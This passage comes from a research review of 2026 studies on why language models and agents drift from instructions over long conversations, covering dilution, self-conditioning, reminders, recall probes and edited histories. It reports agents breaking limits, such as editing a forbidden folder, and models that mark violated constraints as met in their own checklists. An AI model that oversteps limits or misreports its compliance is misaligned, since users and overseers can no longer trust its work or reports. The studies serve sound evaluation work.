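Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, found that models follow a new rule about as well late in a long conversation as at the start. Their benchmark simulates conversations of 50 turns, with rules taken from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns". When the user gave one rule at the first turn, the average accuracy of 11 models fell by 26% by the last turn. When the user replaced the rule every ten turns, accuracy returned each time to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, with forty turns of other text in the context.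 If dilution came from the sheer amount of other text, the models should have followed the later rules poorly from the start.

So a long context alone did not stop the models from following a rule. Whether they follow it seems to depend on how far back the rule is, or on what the model has written since. The result also limits how strong self-conditioning can be here. Canaverde and colleagues had left out rules that models tend to follow without instruction, so at turn 41 most of the earlier replies probably broke the new rule, yet the models followed it at first.

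After each replacement, though, accuracy often fell faster than it had after turn 1. Self-conditioning would explain this if the old replies regained their influence as the new rule became less recent. Dilution would also explain it if a rule needs to be recent to have much effect in a long context. Replacing a rule isn't quite the same as repeating one, since a model that has already broken a rule ten times might respond less well to a repeat of that rule than to a new one.

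Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, added text to try to separate length from other causes. The study ran 4,416 trials with 12 models. Each model investigated a fault in a web application and, at turn 2, read a file with eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five banned something, such as bullet points. At one of six points between turn 5 and turn 25, the user asked for a long summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against the rules.

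The trials had three arms. One used the conversation unchanged. Another added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. The third added, as padding, 20 descriptions of monitoring tools that had the same structure but were less relevant. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 obeyed two of the rules, with 30 trials per turn in each arm.

| Turn | No bullet points, nothing added | No bullet points, cloud tools added | Incident number included, both arms |
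|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 53% | 100% |
| 13 | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 43% | 100% |
| 20 | 27% | 33% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 20% | 100% |

Without any added text, compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 20%, while the incident number was never missing. Gamage attributes the fall to dilution. But the two middle columns differ substantially only at turn 5, when the tool descriptions made the context almost five times as long. From turn 10 on, 10,000 extra tokens made no clear difference. Tool descriptions normally go near the start of the context, so they add length without putting more text between the rules and the final request. Like the result from SEQUOR, this suggests that the distance between the rules and the request, or the model's replies in between, matters more than the length of the context.

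In Gamage's own regression across the models, by contrast, the number of tokens predicted failures and the number of turns did not. But the regression pools models that behaved very differently. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, broke a rule in only two of its 363 trials.

The padding arm should have settled whether simple dilution explains the damage, because any text of that length would then do the same damage. Gamage ran it only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The cloud tools raised the share of summaries that broke at least one rule by 12.7 percentage points in Gemini and 7.3 points in Llama. Length explained 38% of the increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama, even though the padding was longer on average than the text it replaced.

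This is weak support for dilution at best. With about 180 trials in each arm, chance typically produces differences of four or five points, and 38% of Gemini's increase is just under five points. Even the full effect in Llama could be due to chance. A narrower version of dilution, in which only text related to the task competes with the rules, might still be true. But neither model has results for individual rules, so the padding arm does not show whether length contributed to the bullet points. Mistral, which had the clearest decline, had no padding arm.

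The contrast between bans and requirements is also less general than the paper's title suggests. Mistral obeyed the ban on the word "however" in at least 90% of trials at every depth, and Qwen 3.5 left out a required closing tag in most of its summaries. Compliance fell most steeply for the ban on bullet points and, in Mistral, the ban on code blocks. Models use both heavily in technical summaries, so an existing tendency to use them may have made those two rules harder to follow throughout.

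Self-conditioning would explain much of the contrast. Every reply that includes the incident number gives the model another example to copy, and so does every reply with bullet points. A reply that avoids bullet points is a less obvious example to follow. Gamage raises this possibility and suggests testing it by giving the model a history without violations.

Gamage states in the abstract that repeating the rules early enough restores compliance, but none of the three arms tests this. The paper only proposes repetition as a remedy, at an interval based on the turn at which compliance falls to 50% (about 10 turns for Mistral and 7 for Qwen). By then, half of the summaries would already break the rule. Testing the remedy would require only the same script with the rules repeated before the request for a summary.

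### Reminders for working agents

Engineers already build reminders into agents. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that inserts targeted guidance when certain events occur, to counter what Bui calls "instruction fade-out". On this view, the system prompt alone is too far from the decisions it should govern.

Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, came closest to a proper replay. Their system checks a coding agent's proposed action for signs of a known type of error, such as a change that spreads to files with no evident link to the bug. If it finds any, it discards the action, inserts a reminder and has the model choose again from the same state.

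The experiment lacks a comparison in which the agent chooses again without a reminder. The system intervenes only after a bad action, and a model that chooses at random among plausible actions will often do better on a second try. If an agent makes a certain error half the time, retrying after each error would "correct" half of them. Without that comparison, the procedure can't separate the effect of the reminder from luck, although Luo and colleagues describe it as a way to measure causal changes in behaviour.

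The same gap affects their figures for how often agents act on reminders. In a test on 200 coding tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-4B corrected or avoided the error after 45.8% of reminders. The rate rose to 49.3% after training on successful coding runs, and to 77.1% after further training on 2,000 examples of following reminders. The model would presumably have corrected or avoided some of these errors without a reminder.

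The increase still matters to anyone who uses reminders to diagnose drift. A model's response to a reminder depends both on why it drifted and on how well it has learned to act on reminders. Suppose two coding agents drift into "billing" because of dilution, and only one has had this extra training. A reminder might return that agent to its goal but have no effect on the other. An engineer who tested only the agent without the extra training would then wrongly rule out dilution.

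Many of these reminders also contain more than the goal. Some include an instruction to retry with a longer piece of text when an edit fails because the text to replace appears in several places. Others include test results from an earlier failed attempt. An agent that improves after such a reminder may be responding to the useful new information rather than to the restated goal.

Luo and colleagues mainly wanted to make reminders unnecessary, using a method called distillation. They trained two copies of a model, a teacher that saw the reminders and a student that did not. When the student failed a task, training moved its token probabilities toward the teacher's. When it succeeded, training reinforced what it did. With no reminders at test time, the trained 4B model solved an average of 47.9% of tasks across three benchmarks, compared with 41.6% just before distillation and 36.6% before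 any of the training. On the 200 diagnostic tasks, errors fell from 446 in the original model to 222. So changing the weights can prevent many errors that might otherwise seem to result from a long context. The results do not show whether training removed a bad habit or made the model better at using text from much earlier in the context.

*Remember When It Matters* reported that reminders at chosen moments work better than leaving the same information in view, but the difference was fairly small. In its comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 278 customer service tasks with different kinds of help from a second model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus kept a memory of facts, rules and failed attempts, and could write reminders based on it.

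| Help from the second model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Whole memory shown at every step | 58.6% |
| Reminders only when judged useful | 61.2% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% |
| Advice without a stored memory | 60.8% |

Selective reminders beat the whole memory by 2.6 percentage points, or about seven tasks, which could easily be chance. Constant reminders did just as well as selective ones. If the three service domains count equally, selective reminders lead constant ones by 64.3% to 63.5%, an even smaller gap.

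The last row of the table fits poorly with the idea that reminders work by restoring forgotten information. Opus had no stored memory in that condition but still produced nearly the whole gain. It may have restated parts of the task or just given good advice. Opus is the stronger model and solved 66.2% of these tasks by itself, so its messages probably passed some of its judgement on to Sonnet. When Opus also handled the customers, the full system's gain fell from 6.8 points to 2.5.

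### Separating the goal from the rest of the message

Suppose the user of the coding agent writes "Change files only in the reports folder" at step 57, just before the first forbidden edit. This message repeats the limit, but it is also a separate, more recent instruction, which the agent might follow even if it had never seen the first one. People rarely repeat a rule for no reason, so the agent could also take the message as a sign that something has gone wrong or is about to.

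In the rewriting task of Dongre and colleagues, a user who asks for a formal tone and later for personal anecdotes has given conflicting instructions, and a model that adds an anecdote may reasonably be following the later one. Restating the original rule tells the model which instruction has priority. That would help even if the rule had never lost any influence, so an improvement does not show why the model drifted. The problem is worse when the goal is restated at the very end of a conversation, which Laban and colleagues also tested, because the goal is then part of the latest request.

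The hint an agent gets from a reminder's timing can matter as much as the rule the reminder restates. In one airline task in *Remember When It Matters*, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records showed a regular membership. Sonnet paid compensation on the customer's word when it worked alone. With help, it received a reminder to rely on verified records. The reminder restated a rule, but its timing also gave the agent a hint that this customer's claim needed checking.

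None of the reminder experiments above included the most basic control, an irrelevant message of the same length. An experimenter could replay the coding agent's run from step 57 many times with each of the following messages, in the same place and from the same sender.

| Message at step 57 | What it has in common with the real reminder |
|---|---|
| No message, with a new choice of action | A second chance |
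| "The nightly backup finished early this morning." | Length, position and interruption |
| "Please check your recent work for mistakes." | The hint of a problem |
| "Write code comments only in plain English." | A new instruction about a different goal |
| "Change files only in the reports folder." | All of these, plus the limit itself |

Suppose the agent stays in "reports" in 50% of replays with no message, 52% with the backup message, 55% with the rule about comments, 70% with the request to check its work and 88% with the real reminder. Nearly half of the improvement could then come from the hint. The experimenter would need about 75 replays of each kind to distinguish 70% from 88% reliably.

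A high score after the agent is asked to check its work would show only that the agent could still use the original limit. It would not rule out dilution, because the agent might have looked back at its instructions and found a limit that had little influence until then, much as the pointer in the persona study directed models back to their description.

A further control is to delete the limit from the system prompt and send the "reminder" anyway. If the agent obeys it just as often, the message works on its own as a new instruction, and its success doesn't show how much the original limit influenced the agent. SEQUOR's results suggest this could well happen, since models followed brand-new rules at turn 41. The agent's own restatements of its goal, such as those at the checkpoints in the DriftBench benchmark, need similar controls if they stay in the context.

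Checking whether the agent follows rules that the reminder leaves out is also useful. In SEQUOR, the share of replies that obeyed every rule fell by 63% on average when users added rules one at a time without withdrawing the old ones, compared with 38% when users gave three rules together at the start. A reminder about folders might likewise make the coding agent less careful about some other limit. Whoever scores the replays should not see which message the agent received.

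Even a reminder that beats all of these controls might work by emphasis alone. If dilution causes the drift, a reminder should help more when there is more text before it. To test this, the experimenter can give some copies of the agent the failing test at step 3 and others the same test after fifty steps of neutral text, each with and without a reminder. In the worked model from earlier, the reminder would leave the early group on goal 95% of the time, as before, but would bring the late group from 50% back to 95%. Real agents may also be close to 95% at step 3, which leaves little room for improvement, so the failing test has to be tempting enough that some agents go off goal even with a short context.

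## Experiments that ask the agent to state its goal

When a reminder works, the goal may have been missing from the agent's context, or present but with too little influence. A recall probe checks whether the goal is still available. The experimenter asks the agent a question such as "Which files may you change?" in a copy of its context, so the probe can't act as a reminder in the original run.

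Suppose the coding agent has just edited "billing" at step 58 and is asked which files it may edit. If it answers "any file that the tests need", it has lost or misread the limit, and a reminder would supply the missing information. If it answers "only files in the reports folder", the limit is still available to it, so a reminder would have to work in some way other than supplying that information.

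### How DriftBench works

DriftBench, which Garvin Kruthof introduced in *Models Recall What They Violate*, combines recall probes with a kind of reminder. In it, models design scientific studies from 38 research briefs, each with an objective, five to eight hard constraints and three to five banned moves. For example, one brief is for a study of whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties predicts measles outbreaks, excluding counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Under the system prompt, the model must refuse any change that would break a hard constraint and end every answer with a checklist of the constraints.

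Seven models worked on every brief twice in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,116 usable runs.

| Condition | What the user writes after giving the brief |
|---|---|
| Single-shot | Nothing, because the model gives its final proposal in the first reply |
| Neutral | "Continue." four times, then a request for the final proposal |
| Pressure | Four requests for improvements, such as "Make it more novel and more publishable", then a request for the final proposal |
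| Checkpointed | The same as under pressure, plus prompts to reflect on the brief after turns 2 and 4 |

In the longer conversations, a separate call after each of turns 1 to 5 prompted the model to reproduce the objective, constraints and banned moves word for word. An LLM judge scored the final proposal's adherence from 0 to 4, where 4 means the proposal fully and explicitly respects every hard constraint. A run counts as "knows but violates" if the model reproduced at least 80% of these items after turn 5 but its final proposal scored below 4.

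Across 304 pressure runs by four of the models, recall averaged 97.1% after turn 1 and 94.1% after turn 5. The shortfall after turn 5 came entirely from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers often hit a length limit. With a higher limit, its recall was 100%. Many of the proposals still departed from the brief, as the knows-but-violates rates under pressure show.

| Model | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
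|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

### How much of the gap is drift

"Violates" is too strong for most of the knows-but-violates runs. With Opus as the judge, 91% of them scored 3, which means that the proposal stretches one constraint or handles it ambiguously but breaks none. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, about a third scored below 3, which means at least one clear violation.

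The rates also include problems present from the start. With GPT-5.4 judging Sonnet and Opus judging the other models, 33% of single-shot proposals scored below 4, compared with 31% in the neutral condition and 53% under pressure. Only the increase of about 20 percentage points from single-shot to pressure can count as drift.

The paper's worked example is probably not drift either. In the measles study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 1,000 residents instead of 10,000 in its first reply and repeated the error in every later checklist. When probed, it gave the correct figure after turns 1, 3 and 5 but the wrong one after turns 2 and 4. Self-conditioning fits this fairly well, since the model seems to have copied its own mistake while the correct number was still in the brief.

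GPT-5.4 scored adherence about half a point lower than Opus on the same proposals, which moved many of them from 4 to 3, across the threshold. But the difference was nearly the same for single-shot proposals (0.53 points) as for those under pressure (0.55), so the two judges agreed closely on the effect of pressure. The fall in adherence is therefore much better established than any of the rates in the table or the ranking of the worst models.

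Human ratings also support the finding that adherence falls under pressure. Four people, including Kruthof, rated 110 proposals without seeing the models' closing checklists. Average adherence fell from 3.69 for single-shot proposals to 2.59 for those written under pressure, and the share with at least one violation rose from 7.7% to 36.6%. The raters were stricter than the LLM judge, marking 61 of the 486 constraints that both checked as not satisfied, compared with the judge's 26. They also disagreed with each other. In one set of 55 proposals, one rater flagged 31 violations and another flagged 86.

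### Kruthof's case against other explanations

Kruthof compares the results with what several rival explanations would predict. The table gives the main ones with the study's latest figures.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Violations go with failed recall | Recall was nearly perfect |
| Random variation | No consistent direction | Adherence fell under pressure, by 0.32 points on average |
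| High sampling temperature (more random output) | Fewer violations at a lower temperature | Flash-Lite's rate was 76.3% at temperature 1.0 and 82.9% at 0.7 |
| The wording of the requests | Violations only after requests for novelty | After requests for rigour, the rate was 95.2% for Sonnet, 50.0% for Flash-Lite and 18.2% for GPT-5.4 |
| One unusual model | Only that model is affected | Four of seven models were above 50% with Opus as the judge, and six of seven with GPT-5.4 |
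| Deference to the latest request | All models drift equally | Rates ranged from 7.9% to 93.4% with the same judge |

The comparison also finds partial support for the idea that drift levels off, since complexity stabilized but adherence did not.

The last row of the table is the least convincing. Developers train models differently, so models can differ in how much they defer to the latest request. Those with a stronger trained tendency to please the user would drift more under these prompts, which fits the finding that some models drifted a lot and others little.

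Pressure from later messages fits the timing of the decline well. Opus also scored the replies of GPT-5.4 and Flash-Lite at earlier turns. Flash-Lite lost 0.39 points at turn 2, right after the first request for more novelty, and only another 0.05 by turn 5. GPT-5.4 lost almost nothing. When "Continue." replaced the requests, the two models' average did not fall. Dilution or accumulating errors should have produced a more gradual decline, and probably some decline with "Continue." too.

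But the later requests may legitimately conflict with the brief, much as in the rewriting task of Dongre and colleagues, and Kruthof accepts that some of the drift may be a reasonable response. Under pressure, proposals most often broke or stretched limits on resources, such as budgets (26% of checks), and rarely broke or stretched explicit prohibitions (4%). This is roughly what one would expect when a user keeps asking for additions, although a statistical test gave no clear evidence that pressure affected some types of constraint more than others.

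I don't think legitimate conflict explains most of the drift, though. The system prompt specifies which instruction takes priority, and none of the requests includes an instruction to drop a constraint. GPT-5.4 also satisfied both sides of the conflict. Its proposals became more complex under pressure, averaging 0.99 instead of 0.01 on complexity, but Opus still scored its adherence at about 3.9.

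### What the checkpoints separate

Kruthof treats the checkpoints as a diagnostic test, not a remedy. If reviewing the brief lowers the knows-but-violates rate, the constraints could still guide the model once they became prominent again. If the rate stays the same, something else must outweigh them. On this reading, Qwen3-235B responds to a reminder, because its rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0%, but Llama 3.3 70B, whose rate only moved from 93.4% to 92.1%, does not.

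Another experiment tested a more specific reminder. A second model checked the constraints after each of the first five turns and, when it detected a clear violation, added a warning that named the constraint. The table shows each model's knows-but-violates rate, with average adherence in parentheses. GPT-5.4 judged Sonnet, and Opus judged the other models.

| Model | Pressure alone | With checkpoints | With warnings |
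|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% (3.43) | 36.0% (3.63) | 57.9% (3.42) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% (2.71) | 92.1% (2.86) | 89.2% (2.95) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% (3.24) | 72.4% (3.24) | 50.0% (3.50) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% (2.42) | 86.8% (2.87) | 97.4% (2.89) |

The contrast between Qwen and Llama mostly disappears in the adherence scores. Checkpoints raised Qwen's average by 0.20 points and Llama's by 0.15, a difference that chance could easily produce. Llama's violation rate hardly moved because any score short of perfect counts as a violation, even when a proposal improves from 2 to 3. The choice of judge also matters. GPT-5.4 put both models at about 96% under pressure but did not score their checkpointed runs.

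A model can also respond differently to different kinds of reminder. Qwen improved with checkpoints but not with warnings, while Flash-Lite did the reverse. Each model had only about 38 runs with warnings, on different dates from the other runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, an experimenter who tested only one kind of reminder would have wrongly predicted which of these two models the other kind would help.

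A limit of 4,096 tokens per reply also complicates Sonnet's figures, because it cut off the final proposal in 125 of its 304 runs. Raising the limit barely changed Sonnet's rate under pressure (97.4% instead of 98.7%, according to GPT-5.4), so the limit did not create the gap. But it may have made checkpoints look less helpful than they were. Among proposals that ended before the limit, the rate was 26 out of 26 under pressure and 11 out of 20 with checkpoints. These shorter proposals may have been easier to keep within the brief, though, and nobody repeated the checkpointed runs with the higher limit.

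In the human ratings, the share of proposals with at least one violation was almost the same with checkpoints (35.7%) as without them (36.6%), but the share of constraints not satisfied fell from 24.8% to 14.0%.

Asking a model to restate its constraints can even do harm, because the model may recall them wrongly. In *StateWise* (2026), users changed the constraints during the conversation, and Llama 3.1 8B had to list the current ones before each answer. Its lists were correct 0.3% of the time, and it followed the constraints less often than when it didn't write lists.

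### What a correct answer leaves open

DriftBench's probes were unlikely to find that a model had lost the brief, because the brief stayed in the context word for word and the conversation never filled more than 6.3% of the model's context window. Asking a model to reproduce the brief tests whether it can find and copy the text, but doesn't show how much the text influenced its proposal. Probes would be more informative after truncation or compaction, when the goal might be gone from the context. Stated goals can also change along with conduct, as they did for some agents in a trading simulation.

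A six-turn test is also weak evidence about an agent that works for hours. Kruthof found no clear link between the number of tokens and the knows-but-violates rate under pressure, but the estimate was too imprecise to exclude a strong one. A better test of dilution would put the full brief into every turn. Kruthof lists this as an option in the public code repository, *DriftBench*, but the paper reports no results from it.

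Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, ran longer conversations with rules such as an exact word count. At 50 turns, six models broke the rule in 7 of 72 replies, and they stated it correctly in all seven cases. In five of the seven, the model miscounted something in its own reply. A model that can't count its words reliably lacks a skill, so repeating the rule may not help much.

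Their main result is that models could state the rule in 88.6% of 79 failures. That figure may overstate the gap between stating the rule and following it, because a reply could also fail by answering the user's latest question badly. In a smaller audit, 17 of 30 failed replies had followed the rule. The same audit shows that a model may fail to state the rule when asked even if it hasn't lost it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule in six of ten conversations but stated it in only one, and it refused to answer at least once. A question about a model's instructions can look like an attempt to extract confidential text.

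### Stated, reminded and still not followed

Some failures persist under both tests. Zhu and Yuan restated the rule after each failure, which fully restored compliance in 53% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 47 cases and had no effect in 19%. Loss of the goal text is no longer a plausible explanation for cases where restating the rule had no effect, but most of the other explanations are still plausible.

Dilution becomes a less likely explanation, though a reminder may have lost its effect by the time the model acts. In DriftBench, the second checkpoint came before turn 5 and the final proposal at turn 6. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) provides better evidence against dilution, because its poker agents wrote out a betting rule just before each decision. In about a third of the errors the study classified, the agent stated the correct rule and plausible numbers, then announced a decision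 that did not follow from them. Distance from the rule can't explain these errors. But *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that a more prominent prompt format recovered 13 to 21 points of compliance when the prompt also contained a long text, so prominence matters in some tasks.

Drift could also come from a disposition the model had before the conversation began, which would explain why models differ so much under identical prompts. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes an agent that helped people reflect on decisions. It challenged users in about 1% of turns in two studies, although only the second study's prompt asked it to. Long conversations did not create that reluctance. In DriftBench, a trained preference for elaborate proposals could combine with the user's requests, and neither the probes nor the checkpoints can distinguish this from a preference that changed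 during the conversation.

The model may also fail to notice that it has broken the rule, since "knows but violates" requires only that it can state the rule. In DriftBench, the judge found 282 departures by the five commercial models under pressure, with or without checkpoints. In 229 of these, the constraint appeared in the model's own final checklist. The model marked the constraint as met in 196 of those cases and as broken in none. Some of the departures may not be real, since an LLM that reviewed 50 of them judged only 6 to be clear departures and 25 to be unclear.

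Two other studies suggest that checking can narrow the gap. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents often corrected a rule-breaking answer when a user neutrally asked them to double-check it, although GLM models tended to persist. In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), Qwen3-235B often recognized that it needed a tool but did not call it. This error was more common than the reverse error by 43 percentage points in the standard version, but by only 2 points in the version that reasons before answering.

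An experimenter could test this by asking the coding agent both which files it may change and whether its latest edit stayed within that limit. If the agent wrongly says yes to the second question, it has misread the limit or failed to check the edit. If it says no and carries on, it is giving the limit less weight than something else.

Self-conditioning also remains possible, as Flash-Lite's repeated figure of 1,000 residents suggests, and testing it requires changing the agent's record of its own actions.

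## Experiments that rewrite the agent's own history

An experimenter can test for self-conditioning by keeping the goal and every user message the same, changing only what the agent appears to have said or done, and measuring its next action.

In the coding agent example, the edited history described earlier replaces the forbidden edits with permitted ones. An experimenter could also plant forbidden edits in the record of an agent that had behaved well. If self-conditioning causes the drift, the planted edits should lead to more forbidden ones, whereas if dilution causes it, they should make little difference.

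### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues applied this design to arithmetic. Their models received a list of five-letter English words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In the simplest version, the user gave one word per turn, and the model added that word's number to a running total and replied with the result. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the correct replies to those two words are 12 and −18. The list stays in the context, so the task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

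A long task of this kind can fail even if the model never gets worse at it. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and cannot recover from a mistake. It then completes t steps without error with probability p^t. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

rounded up to a whole step. At even odds (s = 0.5), a model that is right 99% of the time lasts −0.693/−0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 95% it lasts 14 steps, and at 99.9% it lasts 693. So an agent that fails most 100-step tasks may not be deteriorating at all, since a constant 99% accuracy would leave only 37% of those tasks free of errors.

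The models did much worse than a constant error rate would suggest. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. By the formula, a model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if its accuracy were about 95.5% per step. Sinha and colleagues also scored each addition separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure also fell over the conversation, so the models were making new mistakes more often, in addition to carrying earlier ones forward.

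To find out why accuracy fell over successive turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share with wrong totals, and compared accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at turn 1. The models had no mistakes to copy, so this loss must come from the longer context. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of planted errors increased. Every history had the same number of turns, so the errors caused this additional loss.

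The split between the two losses is approximate. A history with 99 correct answers also gives the model 99 worked examples, which may partly offset the loss from length. The true loss from length could therefore be larger than the one measured with the error-free history.

Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose, so scale did not remove self-conditioning. Switching to a larger model might therefore fix the decline caused by length but not the decline caused by self-conditioning.

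### What removed the effect

Turning on thinking removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting a model to write out its steps did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the context no longer contains the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model handles each turn more independently.

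The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, which suggests that thinking helped them ignore the record. A model can compute a sum without those answers because the words and their numbers are all still in the context. A coding agent can't ignore its record so easily, because it needs to know which files it has changed and which tests have failed.

Asking models to check their previous total before each addition worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 models early on, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then dropped sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking.

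A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns, also helped. With Gemma 3 12B, performance improved as the window became smaller. The task suits this method unusually well, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. The result is weaker evidence of self-conditioning than the results with planted errors, because the improvement could come from showing the model fewer errors or from shortening the context. Dropping old turns does not lower the share of errors among those that remain, and may raise it, since later turns contain more errors.

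Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in failed runs by more realistic agents. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resembled self-conditioning. They did not edit these agents' histories, however, so the cause is unclear. An agent that repeats a bad search might be copying its first attempt, or it might have misunderstood the task from the start and made the same mistake independently each time.

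### Carrying an error forward

A wrong entry can also do harm just by giving the model a false starting point. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) separated several kinds of failure in a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, Qwen3-8B had to process a record, recognize whether the record's code had appeared before, and write a counter that went up by one, all with thinking turned off.

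Over 20 runs, the counter was never wrong, but the chance of a first error in recognizing repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. A single score for the whole task would have hidden this difference. The rise also appeared among steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history, with 3 errors in 2,682 steps before the midpoint and 5 in 385 after it. The model's own errors can't explain that part of the rise, although eight errors are too few to measure it well.

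Serval then changed one number in the history, adding 10 to the counter at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false value. When an exact statement of the true count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to that count within two steps.

This is different from the effect in the running-sum experiment. The model still added one each time, as instructed, and Sinha and colleagues' scoring of individual additions would count those steps as correct. A coding agent could fail in the same way. If its record contained the false statement "The user approved changes to billing", it might edit "billing" because of that statement, without having become more inclined to break rules.

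Serval also compared the reminder with neutral text of the same length, a control that the earlier reminder experiments lacked. Irrelevant text before each message made the counter fail in 15 of 20 runs. Adding the exact count after that text prevented every failure. When neutral text replaced the count, the counter failed in 19 of 20 runs. So neither the extra length nor the interruption explains why the reminder worked, though its wording may have contributed.

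A single reminder after the first error did not work reliably. Of 15 runs, four stayed correct to the end, four recovered and later relapsed, and five never recovered. The other two recovered only briefly or ended too soon to judge. Repeating the task's rules before every step may even have done harm, since all eight runs with this treatment missed or misreported a repeated code within 25 steps. Serval did not measure intentions or goals, but these results suggest that some reminders may be harmful.

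### Replacing replies with neutral text

A model's own earlier replies also affect its performance on more varied tasks. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used conversations in which a simulated user reveals a task piece by piece, a format from Laban and colleagues. A model given half of a math problem may guess the other half, and its guess is still in the context when the real numbers arrive.

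Li and colleagues kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, this raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect varied widely by model and task.

| Conversations | Change in score with neutral replies |
|---|---|
| All | +0.027 |
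| Function calls | +0.223 |
| Database queries | +0.036 (could be chance) |
| Writing code | −0.133 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, all tasks | −0.149 |

On tasks graded only as right or wrong, replacing the agent's earlier replies with neutral ones turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. An earlier reply can contain useful work as well as a wrong guess. In coding, for example, it may be a draft that needs only a small change, which would explain why removing replies lowered coding scores.

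Replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged" also shortens the context, which could have caused the improvement. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated the word until each neutral reply had as many words as the original. Across the 264 conversations in this comparison, short neutral replies raised scores by 0.069 and length-matched ones by 0.068. Noise-filled histories serve a similar purpose in a trading simulation.

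That is good evidence that length does not explain the whole effect. Length could still explain part of it, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two versions runs from −0.039 to +0.035. If shortening the context had produced half of the improvement, the length-matched replies would have scored about 0.035 lower than the short ones, which is within the interval. A reply made of one word repeated two hundred times is also strange text and may have its own effects.

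In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to real conversations, replacing the assistant's earlier replies with a placeholder or with one-sentence summaries. GPT-5 compared the resulting answers with answers based on the full history. Across four models, the summaries often worked at least as well as the full replies. With the placeholder, answers were modestly worse but about as relevant to the conversation.

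These results partly reflect how people use chatbots. Huang and colleagues estimated that 36.4% of later user messages needed no earlier context, so the history could add little to those answers. The replies in the main experiment also came from the original conversations, not from the models under test. When the researchers used each model's own replies instead, omitting them often made little difference to quality. On math problems that the user revealed piece by piece, omitting the replies restored part of the lost accuracy.

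Huang and colleagues also looked for "context pollution", in which something from an earlier reply wrongly carries over into a later one. An LLM flagged it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. The most common kind, with 39 cases, is close to goal drift, because the model kept to the content or approach of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. Similarly, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to reflect on some code, it wrote another version of the code instead.

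For the 96 flagged replies of the three most common kinds, Huang and colleagues replaced the assistant's whole history with unrelated text of the same length. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and the LLM judge flagged none of the new answers, so length alone did not produce these errors. But this result was very likely, because the judge was looking for errors carried over from earlier replies and the filler contained nothing relevant to carry over. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with its original history. A more informative test would have included that rerun and checked whether the new answers were correct.

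### Editing one reply at a time

Replacing the whole history can't show which reply made the result worse, so Li and colleagues replaced one earlier reply at a time. They selected 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than when it received the full task at once. For each reply, they substituted "Acknowledged" and had the model regenerate everything after it. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one such edit improved the final score.

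This figure lacks a baseline, because Li and colleagues compared each edited run with the original score, not with a new run that left the reply in place. Each conversation had about six editable replies, which gave the model that many more chances to do better. If each rerun had a 15% chance of scoring higher by luck alone, and the reruns were independent, 62% of conversations would show at least one improvement.

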